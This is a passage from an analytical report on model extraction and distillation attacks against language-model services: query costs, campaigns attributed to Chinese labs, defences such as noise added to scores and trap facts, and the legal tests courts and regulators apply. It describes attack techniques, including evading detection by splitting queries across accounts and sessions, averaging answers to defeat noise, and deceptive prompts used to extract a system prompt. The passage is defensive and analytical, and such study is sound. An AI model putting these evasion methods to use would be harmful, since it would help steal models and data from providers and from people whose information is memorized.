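OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the GPT-3.5 models' widths. Twenty million queries is about 24 bits on the scale used for passages, yet the bill for ada was $4. At the illustrative price of $0.0024 a query, the bill would have been $48,000. These queries were only a few tokens long and the models were cheap, so the number of queries is a poor guide to cost unless one also knows their length.

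Carlini and colleagues measure tokens, which determine the bill, separately from queries, which determine how long an attack takes under a rate limit. They could obtain scores for several prompts from one request. Covering ten prompts per request cuts the number of queries to a tenth but only reduces tokens per score from 0.5 to 0.275, before any fixed overhead.

After the researchers reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent it or make it more expensive. Hiding log-probabilities alone would not have stopped it. As long as callers could still adjust token scores, the best method needed 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25, about 15 times as many, which adds roughly four bits to the attack's difficulty.

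A provider could also use the algebra to justify a query limit. To hide any width up to 4,096, a service that reveals five scores per query could allow at most 4,096 / 5, or 819, score-adjusting queries for each prompt. No attacker could then collect enough scores per prompt to work out the model's width. But the provider would have to count queries across all users, which raises privacy problems, and set the limit independently of the true width, because otherwise the limit would reveal it. Another proposed defence adds random dimensions to the last layer. The researchers used it to make GPT-2 Small appear 1,024 wide, and further queries would give the same wrong width.

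### What text alone can reveal

For a service that returns only text, information theory gives a rough minimum number of responses needed to recover the model exactly. A model with 65 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each contains 260 billion bits. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a token carries at most 15 bits, so a 1,000-token response carries at most 15,000 bits. If the parameters were completely unpredictable, recovering all of them would take at least 17 million responses. Real parameters are partly predictable, which lowers the minimum, but no known attack comes close to it.

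Learning a single fact about a model, such as its version, takes far fewer queries than copying it. Zhou and colleagues describe LLMmap, a tool that needs only eight exchanges to identify, with more than 95% accuracy, which of 42 model versions an application uses. It isn't surprising that so few exchanges are enough, because choosing among 42 equally likely versions takes only 5.4 bits of information.

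### Why imitation needs a curve

An attacker who imitates a model trains a copy on its answers, a process called distillation. Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, describe this as a game in which the attacker has a fixed budget of B queries. The attacker's advantage is

Adv = U(B) − U(0),

where U(B) is the copy's usefulness on a chosen set of tasks after B queries and U(0) is its usefulness before any. The attacker wins if the advantage exceeds a threshold γ. A query count therefore depends on the tasks, the starting model, the training method and γ. Changing γ can change the count enormously, so it is more informative to plot U(B) over a range of budgets.

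The attacker's starting model matters because most attackers begin with one that is already capable. In *Caliber*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models on a larger one's answers to 12,042 exam questions. The larger model scored 72.0% on a separate set of questions. The last column shows how much of the difference between each small model's score and the larger model's score the training removed.

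| Size of copy | Score before | Score after | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 44.1% | 51.1% | 25% |
| 1.5 billion | 59.0% | 62.1% | 24% |
| 3 billion | 64.2% | 67.8% | 46% |

The largest copy was at 89% of the original's score before the first query and ended at 94%, so the final score alone overstates how much the attack copied. Like a negative control in text extraction, the score at zero queries shows how much of the similarity doesn't come from the attack.

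The choice of similarity measure also matters. Two models that each answer 70% of questions correctly might give the same answer to as few as 40% of them, so researchers often report agreement, the share of questions to which the copy and the original give the same answer. Zhou and colleagues cite a study by Gudibande and others, which found that imitation mostly transfers style and rarely factual knowledge or capability. A curve based on similarity of style would then rise much sooner than one based on correct answers.

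### How efficient can the queries be?

Attackers can learn more from a small number of queries by choosing their questions. In Dai and Dong's experiments, the attacker starts with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the copy and repeatedly asks GPT-4.1 about the topics where the copy is most uncertain. New questions come from names and concepts in the previous answers, and the program groups similar questions to avoid repetition. Dai and Dong measure the copy's agreement with GPT-4.1 on medical, financial and legal tests after 100, 200, 300, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 queries. Reporting agreement at several query counts is the right way to present such a result, but these counts cover only the start of the curve for a narrow specialist copy, so they can't be extrapolated to the number needed to copy a general-purpose model.

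Researchers also expect a copy to learn more per query from full lists of scores than from single answers, because the scores show which wrong answers the original rated as plausible. This advantage may shrink as the number of queries grows. In an image-recognition test by Wang and colleagues, the original was 64.0% accurate. Copies trained from scratch on 25,000 queries reached about 60% with either full scores or only the predicted labels, so hiding the scores would have done little to stop this attacker.

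### The campaigns of 2026

The largest published query counts for imitation come from accusations rather than experiments. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, based on request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans.

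A larger accusation followed in June. In the Reuters article *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Freifeld (2026) described a letter in which Anthropic blamed Alibaba for more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. That is about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day if spread evenly over the 45 days, which is well within what a programmer might send in ordinary work.

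Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on September 10, 2026, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the American radio station WDEZ, the company said it had disrupted attacks from seven Chinese labs and again described the operation it linked to Alibaba as the largest.

The NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations that month in a joint advisory (2026) on distillation by Chinese AI companies. It alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI took "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. At least one detail can't be right, because the advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until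 September 2025.

China's commerce ministry said the American officials' accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter for the state-run Global Times in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment at the time. The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to hold back China's progress and said distillation is common across the industry. Anthropic also describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate method, so the dispute is about whether these companies used it on someone else's model without permission, and on what scale.

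### What the totals reveal about the minimum

If the accusations are accurate, someone could collect tens of millions of answers before the provider stopped them. The companies may have collected far more than they needed, so the totals don't establish how many answers a copy takes. The published totals also don't come with a measurement of how much each resulting model improved. Without U(0) and U(B), the 28.8 million figure can't be plotted as a point on the curve.

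The totals also combine different activities. The advisory says that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development, so some of its traffic may have been ordinary work. Anthropic says that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. That looks like a continuing effort to keep up with new models, so no particular number of queries would complete it. A company that distilled several providers' models would also have needed fewer answers from each.

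The totals could also be too low, because a provider can count only the accounts it detects. They therefore give neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of queries that a copy requires. To find the minimum for a given standard of performance, someone would have to train otherwise identical copies on, say, 1%, 10% and 100% of the collected answers and compare the results. Of the parties to the dispute, only the accused companies could run that test on the answers they used.

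The numbers are more useful for judging whether an attacker can afford the queries. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, 28.8 million responses of 1,000 tokens would cost about $1.2 million, excluding input tokens. The actual cost may have been quite different, because prices and response lengths varied and the advisory says the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them. Wang and colleagues note that training Llama 3 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $62 million. A company that distills still has to train its own model, but a million dollars for data would add little to a training budget of that size.

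### Making each query cost more

Dziedzic and others proposed calibrated proof of work in 2022. The caller's computer must solve a puzzle before it receives an answer, and the puzzle gets harder as the caller's queries reveal more about the model. The defense doesn't change the number of queries needed, but it raises the work factor.

The calibration is essential, because giving everyone the same puzzle would barely affect a large company. If every answer required two seconds of computing, the 28.8 million exchanges would take 16,000 processor-hours and cost $800 at an assumed five cents an hour. To add a million dollars to the attacker's bill, each puzzle would have to take about 42 minutes, and no ordinary user would wait that long. The scheme therefore has to give attackers much harder puzzles than everyone else, which is difficult when an attacker's questions resemble a customer's. Dai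 and Dong list proof of work among the defences that typically make a service worse for legitimate users.

### Adding noise to the scores

Wang and colleagues propose a defence called Caliber, which raises the number of queries needed to copy a model. It adds random noise to the scores that a service returns to accounts suspected of extraction. The provider chooses how accurate the service should remain for those accounts, and Caliber calculates how much noise to add. Across eight language models, the resulting accuracy was within 1.4% of the target on average.

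An attacker can repeat each question and average the answers. If the noise has variance σ², the average of M answers has variance σ²/M. Wang and colleagues prove that no other way of combining repeated answers has a lower worst-case error. Reducing the variance to a sixteenth therefore takes at least 16 queries per input. The table shows how well averaging worked in an image-recognition test, where the provider had set the noise to preserve 75% of the original model's accuracy. A copy trained on clean scores reached 60.5%.

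| Queries per image | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 54.3% |
| 4 | 56.9% |
| 8 | 59.2% |
| 16 | 60.4% |

A nearly clean copy therefore took about 16 times as many queries, and Wang and colleagues consider the copies made with four to eight times as many usable. The defence adds four bits for a nearly clean copy and two or three for a usable one. If the service always adds the same noise to the same image, repeating a query doesn't help, and the copy stayed at 50.3% after 16 queries. The attacker would then have to use slightly different versions of each image, which is possible but takes more work.

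The proof covers only the recovery of the clean scores for one input. A copy learns from many inputs, which averages out some of the noise without any repeated queries. In the main image test, the noise reduced the original's accuracy from 64.0% to 47.2%, but the three copies trained on its noisy answers scored between 49.3% and 51.5%, higher than the noisy service itself. How many queries a copy needs overall under this defence is still unknown.

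On exam questions, the same setting removed all the benefit of distillation for the two larger Qwen copies, which scored 0.4 and 1.3 points lower after 12,042 queries than before training. The smallest copy still gained 2.3 points, compared with 7.0 without the defence. These differences are modest for a test of 2,000 questions, and the attacker could discard a copy that had become worse.

Users whom the provider doesn't suspect get normal answers, but those it flags by mistake get worse ones. In the exam test, the model's accuracy would have fallen from 72.0% to 53.1% for a wrongly flagged user. Such users could outnumber the attackers. If 25,000 of a provider's five million accounts are fraudulent and it wrongly flags 1% of the rest, nearly 50,000 honest users are affected. Wang and colleagues argue that this is still gentler than banning them, and recommend letting users appeal and regularly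 checking whom the detector flags.

Caliber works best for services that return scores, which many chatbots don't. When a service returns only a label, the provider can still use the noise to change some labels. In the image test, an attacker who queried each image 64 times and took a majority vote brought the copy back to only 56.0%, compared with 60.5% without the defence. But honest users also get the changed labels, which may be wrong. The researchers haven't tested the method on free-form writing, where errors might accumulate from one token to the next.

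### Wasting the attacker's budget

For text, the American agencies recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. Dai and Dong tested one version of this. They prepared 1,500 accurate but useless facts for each field, such as details of the ancient theory of the four humours for medicine. When a session looks suspicious, the service adds a sentence to its answer mentioning one of these topics. An attacker who follows up on unfamiliar concepts then asks about that topic, and each answer leads to more such topics.

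This reduced agreement between copy and original by 6.2% on average, without lowering the accuracy of answers to legitimate users. The reduction is small, but the number of extra queries needed to make up for it depends on how steeply agreement rises with the query budget. Recovering 6.2% could take many more queries if agreement rises slowly, but might take only a few near the beginning of a steep curve.

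The defence also depends on recognizing the attacker. Its suspicion score rises with long questions, words such as "explain" and "which", and the number of queries in a session relative to an assumed budget. With a budget of 2,000, a session containing only long questions with such words would cross the threshold after about 286 queries. An account that sent 26 queries a day, the average in the campaign attributed to Alibaba, would never cross the threshold if it started a new session each day. Dai and Dong acknowledge that splitting queries across sessions delays detection, and that the trap works less well on attackers who don't base their next question on the last answer.

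## How easy must extraction be before the law takes notice?

The law on extraction often depends on how easy or likely extraction is, but it describes this with words such as "can", "insignificant" and "readily". No court or regulator in the main disputes appears to have set a threshold in queries or money.

Copyright liability depends heavily on whether a model that has memorized a work counts as a copy of it. If it does, the developer and anyone who downloads the weights may infringe even if nobody extracts the work, and a court could order the model destroyed. If only outputs count as copies, the developer's liability depends on what users receive.

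### Two rulings in one week

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached opposite conclusions on this question within a week of each other.

In the Munich case, the music rights manager GEMA sued OpenAI over GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a dispute about the lyrics of nine German songs. According to the headnotes of LG München I's judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a court can establish memorization by comparing the original work with the output of a simple prompt. Such memorization counts as reproduction because the work is physically fixed in the model and can be made perceptible, even if only indirectly. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court considered it irrelevant that the model stores the lyrics as probability values instead of as a plain copy.

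The court also ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex, according to PwC's *LG München*. This is a less formal version of the reasoning behind the 50-token minimum. A summary on Mondaq mentions token probabilities "often close to 100%" for the memorized text. Lyrics with probabilities that high were probably among the easiest text to extract.

The ruling therefore establishes that easy extraction is enough, but not how much harder extraction could be before the result changed. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that obtaining the lyrics required no deceptive prompting. Thyagarajan's *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* reports that the court also held that simple prompts do not transfer liability for the outputs to the user, so it could still be argued that elaborate prompts might.

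The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator made by Stability AI. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, dropped its claims about training and outputs before judgment. It had accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK. Its remaining copyright claim was that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported or distributed. The judge rejected this claim because the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works", as quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory. She described the model's weights as the product of patterns and features learned in training.

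The Munich court had evidence that the model had output the lyrics, but Getty had dropped its output claims in London, so that ruling didn't depend on how easily anyone could extract a particular photograph. The courts' reasoning still conflicts, because the Munich court treated learned probabilities as a possible form of storage.

Neither ruling is final. Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025, and argues that something can be an "infringing copy" even if nobody made an actual copy. Tobitt (2025) quotes a High Court judge who thought the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* listed the appeal as pending in May 2026. Even a win might have limited effect, because Stability distributes the weights in the UK only for the downloadable version (Taylor Wessing, 2026). The web version,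 which someone with only black-box access would be using, runs on servers abroad and so would presumably not infringe under Getty's rule.

OpenAI's appeal was also undecided on July 31, 2026, when the Munich court largely sided with GEMA in a second case, against the music generator Suno. *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de, presents the main issue as whether Suno needed a licence to train on six songs. That question doesn't depend on how easily the songs can be extracted. The Suno ruling isn't final either. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must pay damages, while *KI-Urteil* describes the question of payment as still open.

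### The first case at the EU's highest court

A ruling from the Court of Justice of the European Union would carry more weight than either national judgment. Its first case on generative AI comes from Like Company, a Hungarian publisher that sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its news articles. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, delivered his opinion on November 3, 2026. The Court appears not to have ruled as of late November.

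Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the two questions about training. He saw no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the articles, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He also said that training isn't an "online use" of a press publication, the kind of use the publisher's right covers. He discusses training and the trained model anyway in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), but warns that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional.

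One of those views is that the EU's exception for text and data mining usually permits training if the developer has lawful access to the works. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, adds that the Court often follows such opinions but doesn't have to. The Munich court had refused to apply the same exception to memorized lyrics, because keeping a copy in the model serves no further mining purpose. The two positions are compatible if training is lawful but retaining a recoverable copy is not, in which case the difficulty of extraction would still matter.

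Szpunar wanted the Court to answer only questions about articles that Gemini retrieves from the web while responding. Those questions don't involve extraction from the model's weights, so the Court could decide the case without saying when a model contains a copy.

### Lemley and Cooper's prediction

American courts haven't yet decided whether a model is a copy of what it has memorized. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will consider a model a copy of a work only if someone can extract the work "with relatively little effort". Lemley has represented AI companies in several copyright lawsuits, though he had no such clients as of July 2026.

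The American statute doesn't settle the matter. It defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed", meaning stable enough for people to perceive, reproduce or communicate it for more than a transitory period. But the definition of "fixed" also requires that this be done with the author's authority, so on a literal reading an unauthorized copy would not be a copy, and nobody could infringe by making one. Courts ignore this problem, and Lemley and Cooper conclude that judges will have to rely on the law's purpose and on comparisons with older technology.

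These comparisons depend on how much a person has to put in to get the work out. A file name is enough to retrieve a stored book. Microsoft Word contains every letter needed for *Hamlet*, but a user can get the play out only by typing it. Some video games generate new planets when a player arrives, and a court would probably say that those planets weren't in the game beforehand. Llama 3.1 70B is more like the stored file when it reproduces nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from a few opening words.

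Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find a copy of *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B. They expect courts to find no copy of works like *Sandman Slim*, which models do not produce even after thousands or tens of thousands of attempts. Other works fall in between and take hundreds or thousands of attempts to extract. Suppose one output in 1,000 copies the book. The other 999 were presumably not stored in the model beforehand, because a model that stored every possible output would hold more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. By the same reasoning, the copy did not exist until the model generated it. Lemley and Cooper conclude that for works needing thousands of attempts, there is "likely no copy as the law uses the term".

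They also give a good reason to doubt this. The copied output may have a probability of one in 1,000 while each other possible output has a probability of one in 100 million. The memorized text is then far more likely than anything else the model could write, which suggests that the model does contain it in some sense.

The number of attempts also depends on the decoding method, since beam search can often return a passage in one attempt when sampling produces it once in 1,000 queries. Lemley and Cooper accept that such works can be reliably retrieved with one prompt. A claimant with the weights could therefore show that extraction is easy, while a chatbot user who can't run beam search would find it hard. The test doesn't specify which of them a court should consider.

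Even if a court found that a model's weights contained a copy, the developer might have a defence. Copyright law disregards trivial copying, and some courts have considered how noticeable the copied work is, for example when a picture appears briefly in the background of a film. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a copy in the weights might be trivial if nobody can practically extract it. They would take a service's output filters into account, and they think few users would make 1,000 attempts to obtain something available elsewhere. Their approach would extend existing law, and they cite a study that found the triviality defence usually fails. Fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying, might also protect the developer.

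Lemley and Cooper call their conclusion unsatisfying. Whether a model contains a copy would depend on the model, the work and the state of extraction research. A better extraction technique could therefore turn a lawful model into an infringing one without any change to its weights. The rule would also expose developers of open models to more liability, because each download makes another copy of whatever the weights contain.

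### Any memorized work, or only the output

A broader rule would treat every memorized work as a copy. Cooper and Grimmelmann argued for something close to this in *The Files are in the Computer*. They point out that the statute's test is whether a work "can" be perceived or reproduced from an object, and argue that even a small probability meets it. But a model gives some probability to every possible text, so they require the probability to be high enough to rule out coincidence.

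The bar for counting as a copy may be much lower than easy extraction. Lemley and Cooper report that prose from books a model hadn't trained on had probabilities between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻¹⁶. A passage with a probability of one in a trillion would be well above that range, so it could count as a copy even though hardly anyone could afford to extract it by sampling. The US Copyright Office similarly reasons that the weights are fixed in a tangible medium, and so is anything they contain. Lemley and Cooper object that the Office cites no case in support.

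Haviv and others, including the four researchers who criticized near access-freeness, take the opposite view, that only outputs should matter. They argue that extraction depends too heavily on the prompt to prove that the model contains the work. They compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where the scan carries information about what the person saw but a separate system produces the image.

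Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction has no such separate system, because the model under test generates the text itself. A well-controlled experiment can also rule out the prompt as the source. They still share the policy goal and would prefer a rule about infringing output, but they doubt whether current American law allows it, since courts have rejected the idea that a copy must communicate the work to someone. Several courts have held that data buffered for a few seconds during streaming isn't fixed, but model weights last much longer.

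### How American courts have used extraction evidence

So far, American judges have considered extraction mostly in fair use cases. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided in June 2025, the plaintiffs argued that the trained models retained compressed copies of their books. Judge William Alsup assumed this was true but still held that training was fair use. The plaintiffs hadn't alleged that any infringing text reached users, and Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to prevent this. He added that infringing outputs would have made it a different case. His reasoning emphasized what the whole service let through to users, not what an expert might extract from the model's weights.

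Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He noted that even prompts designed to make Llama repeat its training text had produced no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books. That is close to the 50-token minimum researchers use for counting extraction, though he wasn't setting a legal threshold. Taylor Wessing explains that the court treated such repetition as a risk to the market for the books and didn't analyse whether the weights were a copy.

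The choice of plaintiffs probably mattered. Almost none of plaintiff Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* could be extracted from Llama 3.1 70B. Most of *Harry Potter* could, but J.K. Rowling wasn't a plaintiff. Someone suing over a heavily memorized book could have presented much stronger evidence about the same model.

In *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, the parties dispute how much effort extraction took. The newspaper sued in December 2023 and submitted 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing its articles. OpenAI responded that the Times had made tens of thousands of attempts, pasted parts of its own articles into the prompts and exploited a bug. It accused the newspaper of paying someone to "hack" its products. The Times said it had only prompted the model with the first few words or sentences of its articles.

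Both accounts could be true. If the Times made 20,000 attempts, it needed an average of 200 for each of its 100 examples. That would be a lot for a casual reader but very little for a program. OpenAI also doesn't separate the attempts made to find a working prompt from those needed afterward, and a later user who had the prompt could skip the search. Using article openings in the prompts is less of an objection when the target is the rest of the article, because many people can see the opening without paying.

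In April 2025, the court refused to dismiss the claim that OpenAI's outputs were substantially similar to the newspaper's work. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling didn't settle how much effort it took to produce the examples or whether that effort mattered.

### Personal data and "insignificant" likelihood

European data protection law comes closer to a direct test of an attacker's effort. It applies to information about an identifiable person, so it doesn't cover a model that counts as anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explained when a model counts as anonymous.

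The opinion sets two conditions. The likelihood of directly extracting personal data about people in the training set must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data from queries, whether intentionally or not. Under the opinion, direct extraction includes probabilistic extraction, so a developer can't meet the first condition just by showing that greedy decoding fails. The likelihood must be insignificant for each person, so a low average over the training set could hide a violation.

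Regulators must take into account "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. The phrase comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, which lists cost, time, current technology and technological developments as relevant factors. The word "insignificant" comes from *Breyer* (2016), in which the Court of Justice held that the risk of identification is insignificant if the law prohibits the means of identification, or if identifying someone would take a disproportionate effort in time, cost and labour.

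The opinion also discusses which attacks developers should test for, including making the model repeat training text, inferring whether someone's data were in the training set, and reconstructing data from the model. A publicly available model calls for more demanding tests than one that only a company's employees can use. Regulators should also consider people who were never meant to have access to the model.

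None of this sets a numerical threshold, and regulators haven't always agreed that models contain personal data to extract. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models store no personal data, so merely storing a model doesn't count as processing such data. The Board's opinion rejects such a general rule and requires a case-by-case assessment.

A later ruling may make the answer depend more on who holds the data. In September 2025, the Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data stripped of direct identifiers aren't necessarily personal data for everyone. It depends on whether the holder can reasonably identify someone from them. By analogy, the same model might be personal data for a developer who holds the training set but not for a customer who can only send a few queries. This analogy is uncertain because the case wasn't about AI models.

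### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law considers both the owner's effort to protect information and the effort others would need to obtain it. Under the American Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret. The information must also have economic value because competitors don't know it and can't "readily" ascertain it through proper means. EU law has similar conditions.

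For a system prompt, reasonable measures might include telling the model not to reveal it, filtering outputs and banning extraction in the terms of service. The law doesn't require perfect security, but the owner's legal protection is weaker if the chatbot reveals the prompt to anyone who asks, because a competitor can then argue that the measures were inadequate and that the prompt was readily ascertainable.

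The American statute treats reverse engineering, which is working out how a product functions by studying it, as a proper means, unlike theft, misrepresentation or breach of a duty of secrecy. Someone who learns about a model by asking it ordinary questions can therefore claim to have reverse-engineered it. That argument would be weaker for anyone who used fraudulent accounts like those Anthropic described in its complaints about distillation. It is less clear whether breaking a website's terms of service is enough to make the means improper.

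The time and expense of discovering a secret also matter. Under the official comment to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, someone who discovers a secret through long and expensive reverse engineering can hold a trade secret in the result. A secret that is this hard to discover is therefore not readily ascertainable.

The medical-AI company OpenEvidence brought a claim of this kind in 2025, alleging that its competitor Pathway Medical used deceptive prompts to obtain its system prompt. *Compulife v. Newman*, an older case about an insurance database, gives a better idea of how a court might treat large numbers of queries. The database's owner let the public request free life-insurance quotes, and a program run for competitors collected more than 43 million of them.

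The trial court found no misappropriation because every quote was public, but a federal appeals court disagreed in 2020. It reasoned that collecting enough quotes must at some point amount to taking the database, though it didn't identify that point. It also reasoned that permission for people to request quotes by hand didn't necessarily cover a robot. A second trial found misappropriation, and the appeals court upheld that finding in 2024. By analogy, an attacker who sends millions of queries to copy a model could face liability even if each answer is available to any customer.

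### The tests side by side

| Test | Whose effort counts | Which methods count | Does cost matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich ruling | An ordinary user's | Simple prompts were enough | Not considered |
| London ruling | Nobody's | None, because the model stored no copy | No |
| Lemley and Cooper's prediction | Unclear: a researcher's or a user's | Current extraction methods | Yes, as the number of attempts |
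| Any memorized work is a copy | Nobody's | Any that rules out coincidence | No |
| Only outputs matter | Actual users' | Whatever produced the output | Only indirectly |
| Opinion 28/2024 | The developer's or anyone else's | All means reasonably likely to be used | Yes, including time |
| Trade-secret law | A competitor's | Proper means, in judging what is readily ascertainable | Yes |

The tests can lead to different results for the same attack. Suppose an expensive method extracts a phone number, a novel and a system prompt from one model, but only through fraudulent accounts. A privacy regulator might take the method into account if someone was reasonably likely to use it. A court following Lemley and Cooper might find that the model contains no copy of the novel, because extracting it took too much effort. In a trade-secret case, the fraud would help the owner of the system prompt, since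 a competitor who had to lie to obtain it would struggle to argue that it was readily ascertainable through proper means.

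## Can anyone defend a particular threshold?

The researchers who developed these measures haven't set a threshold either. Hayes and colleagues define extraction by a number of queries, n, and a chance of success, p, but "deliberately do not prescribe" values for them. They argue that reasonable values depend on the information. A developer might release a model that readily repeats stock phrases, but not one that repeats personal details just as readily. Liu and colleagues prefer a single figure, the security level b, partly because they think it is clearer for governance than a pair of numbers, but they don't recommend a value for it.

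Both papers suggest starting from the attacker's query budget. Hayes and colleagues propose that the provider set n above that budget and enforce it with a rate limit. The provider still has to choose p. If the expected query count equals the attacker's budget, the attacker has a 63% chance of success. Reducing that to 1% requires an expected count about 100 times the budget, or 6.6 more bits.

### Can rate limits enforce a budget?

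Suppose a service allows each account 1,000 queries a day and wants to keep any attacker below a million in total. One account would need 1,000 days to reach a million. But 25,000 accounts, roughly the number in the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, could reach it in under an hour. To keep that attacker below a million queries over the campaign's 45 days, the service would have to limit each account to less than one query a day.

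Rate limits still make an attack harder, because the attacker needs accounts as well as queries. A provider that verifies identities or payment details makes each account harder to get. Liu and colleagues also suggest blocking sequences of queries that look like probing, but they note that access controls assume the provider can attribute queries to individuals.

Resellers can undermine that assumption without any fraud. Zhou and colleagues describe intermediaries that relay traffic between application developers and model providers. To the provider, a reseller with 10,000 customers may look like one busy account. A limit strict enough to stop one attacker among them would also cut off the other customers, so the provider has to rely on the reseller to tell its customers apart.

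Some passages are so easy to extract that no rate limit could protect them. The passage that Pythia 12B returned 16.2% of the time takes about six queries on average to extract, and no useful service could cut its customers off after five. Providers also can't count or limit queries to an open model once someone has downloaded it.

Information whose release does lasting harm is a different problem, because a rate limit restricts each attacker but not the number of attackers. If 1,000 people each have a 1% chance of extracting a phone number within their limits, at least one of them will almost certainly succeed. That person can then publish the number, so the others can get it without querying the model.

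### What could a number rest on?

The traditional basis for a threshold is an attacker's budget, which a provider can estimate from prices. Using a budget also keeps the provider from spending money on defences against attacks that nobody could afford. But it is hard to decide which attacker to plan for. At $0.001 a query, a student with $20 can send 20,000 queries and a company with $1 million can send a billion, a difference of almost 16 bits. A budget also doesn't account for what the content is worth, and few people would spend $1 million to extract a poem they could buy for $10.

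A threshold can be based on the price of a lawful copy. A $10 e-book of 100,000 tokens contains 2,000 passages of 50 tokens. At $0.001 a query, extracting the book costs more than buying it if each passage takes more than five queries on average. Five queries correspond to a threshold of only 2.3 bits, and the true cost would be higher because the attacker also has to recognize each correct passage. For a popular book, this is a sensible way to estimate how many sales extraction might replace. But it doesn't work for a phone number or an unpublished manuscript, which have no lawful price, and it doesn't cover users who receive a passage without trying to extract it. An author's legal rights also don't depend on whether the copier saved money.

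A third approach is to limit expected harm, which is the number of queries multiplied by the chance that each one causes a leak and by the damage a leak does. This allows different kinds of content, such as a phone number and a novel, to be compared on the same scale. If one leak does ten times as much damage as another, it needs 3.3 more bits of protection to keep the expected harm equal. The calculation also accounts for how many people use the service, which the first two approaches leave out. However, nobody has a reliable figure for the damage done by a leaked medical record, and a low average can hide a severe loss to one person. The provider would also be choosing how much harm to accept on behalf of people who never agreed to the risk.

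Comparing the model with one that never saw the text may not remove the need to choose a number. If a model could have guessed a passage without training on it, the provider's use of the passage did little to make extraction easier. But the comparison can also detect memorization that has no practical consequence, so Cooper and colleagues also require near-certain extraction within a realistic number of queries. And it can miss a predictable passage even if the model produces it constantly.

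Liu and colleagues suggest two such reference points. They consider a passage comparatively safe if extracting it takes more queries than guessing it without access to the model, and high-risk if extracting it is easier than getting the model to repeat a passage already in the prompt. They report that over 99% of the ten-token passages they tested met the high-risk criterion. Flagging nearly every passage would give a developer little help in deciding what to fix.

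In their study of 200 books, Cooper and colleagues used a 0.1% cutoff, about 10 bits, as a conservative standard of scientific evidence, not as a safety threshold. They say that copyright law and policy may need a different bar, because the practical risk may be limited if copying a work once takes thousands of prompts.

Regulators could instead require the best available practice. They wouldn't have to know the right threshold, and the requirement would become stricter as defences improved. For example, they could reasonably expect other developers to try something like the training methods that cut extraction from 20% to 0.4% of passages in Liu and colleagues' tests. But 0.4% of a million passages is 4,000, and a best-practice rule wouldn't determine whether that is acceptable. The rule would also be weak if the whole industry did very little, because a developer could comply just by matching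 the others.

### A $1,000 attacker and a billion queries a day

An attacker with $1,000 can send a million queries at $0.001 each. If a provider wants the attacker to extract a particular passage no more than once on average, the passage needs a security level of about 20 bits.

Now suppose the provider has a million protected passages and handles a billion queries a day, or 3.65 × 10¹¹ a year. It will accept one expected emission of protected text a year. In the worst case, where every query might produce any of the passages, the requirement is

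10⁶ × 3.65 × 10¹¹ × 2^(−b) ≤ 1,

which gives

b ≥ log₂(10⁶) + log₂(3.65 × 10¹¹) ≈ 20 + 38 = 58 bits.

This applies Liu and colleagues' rule that b should be at least log₂ M + log₂(1/γ), where M is the number of passages and γ is the acceptable chance of an emission per query.

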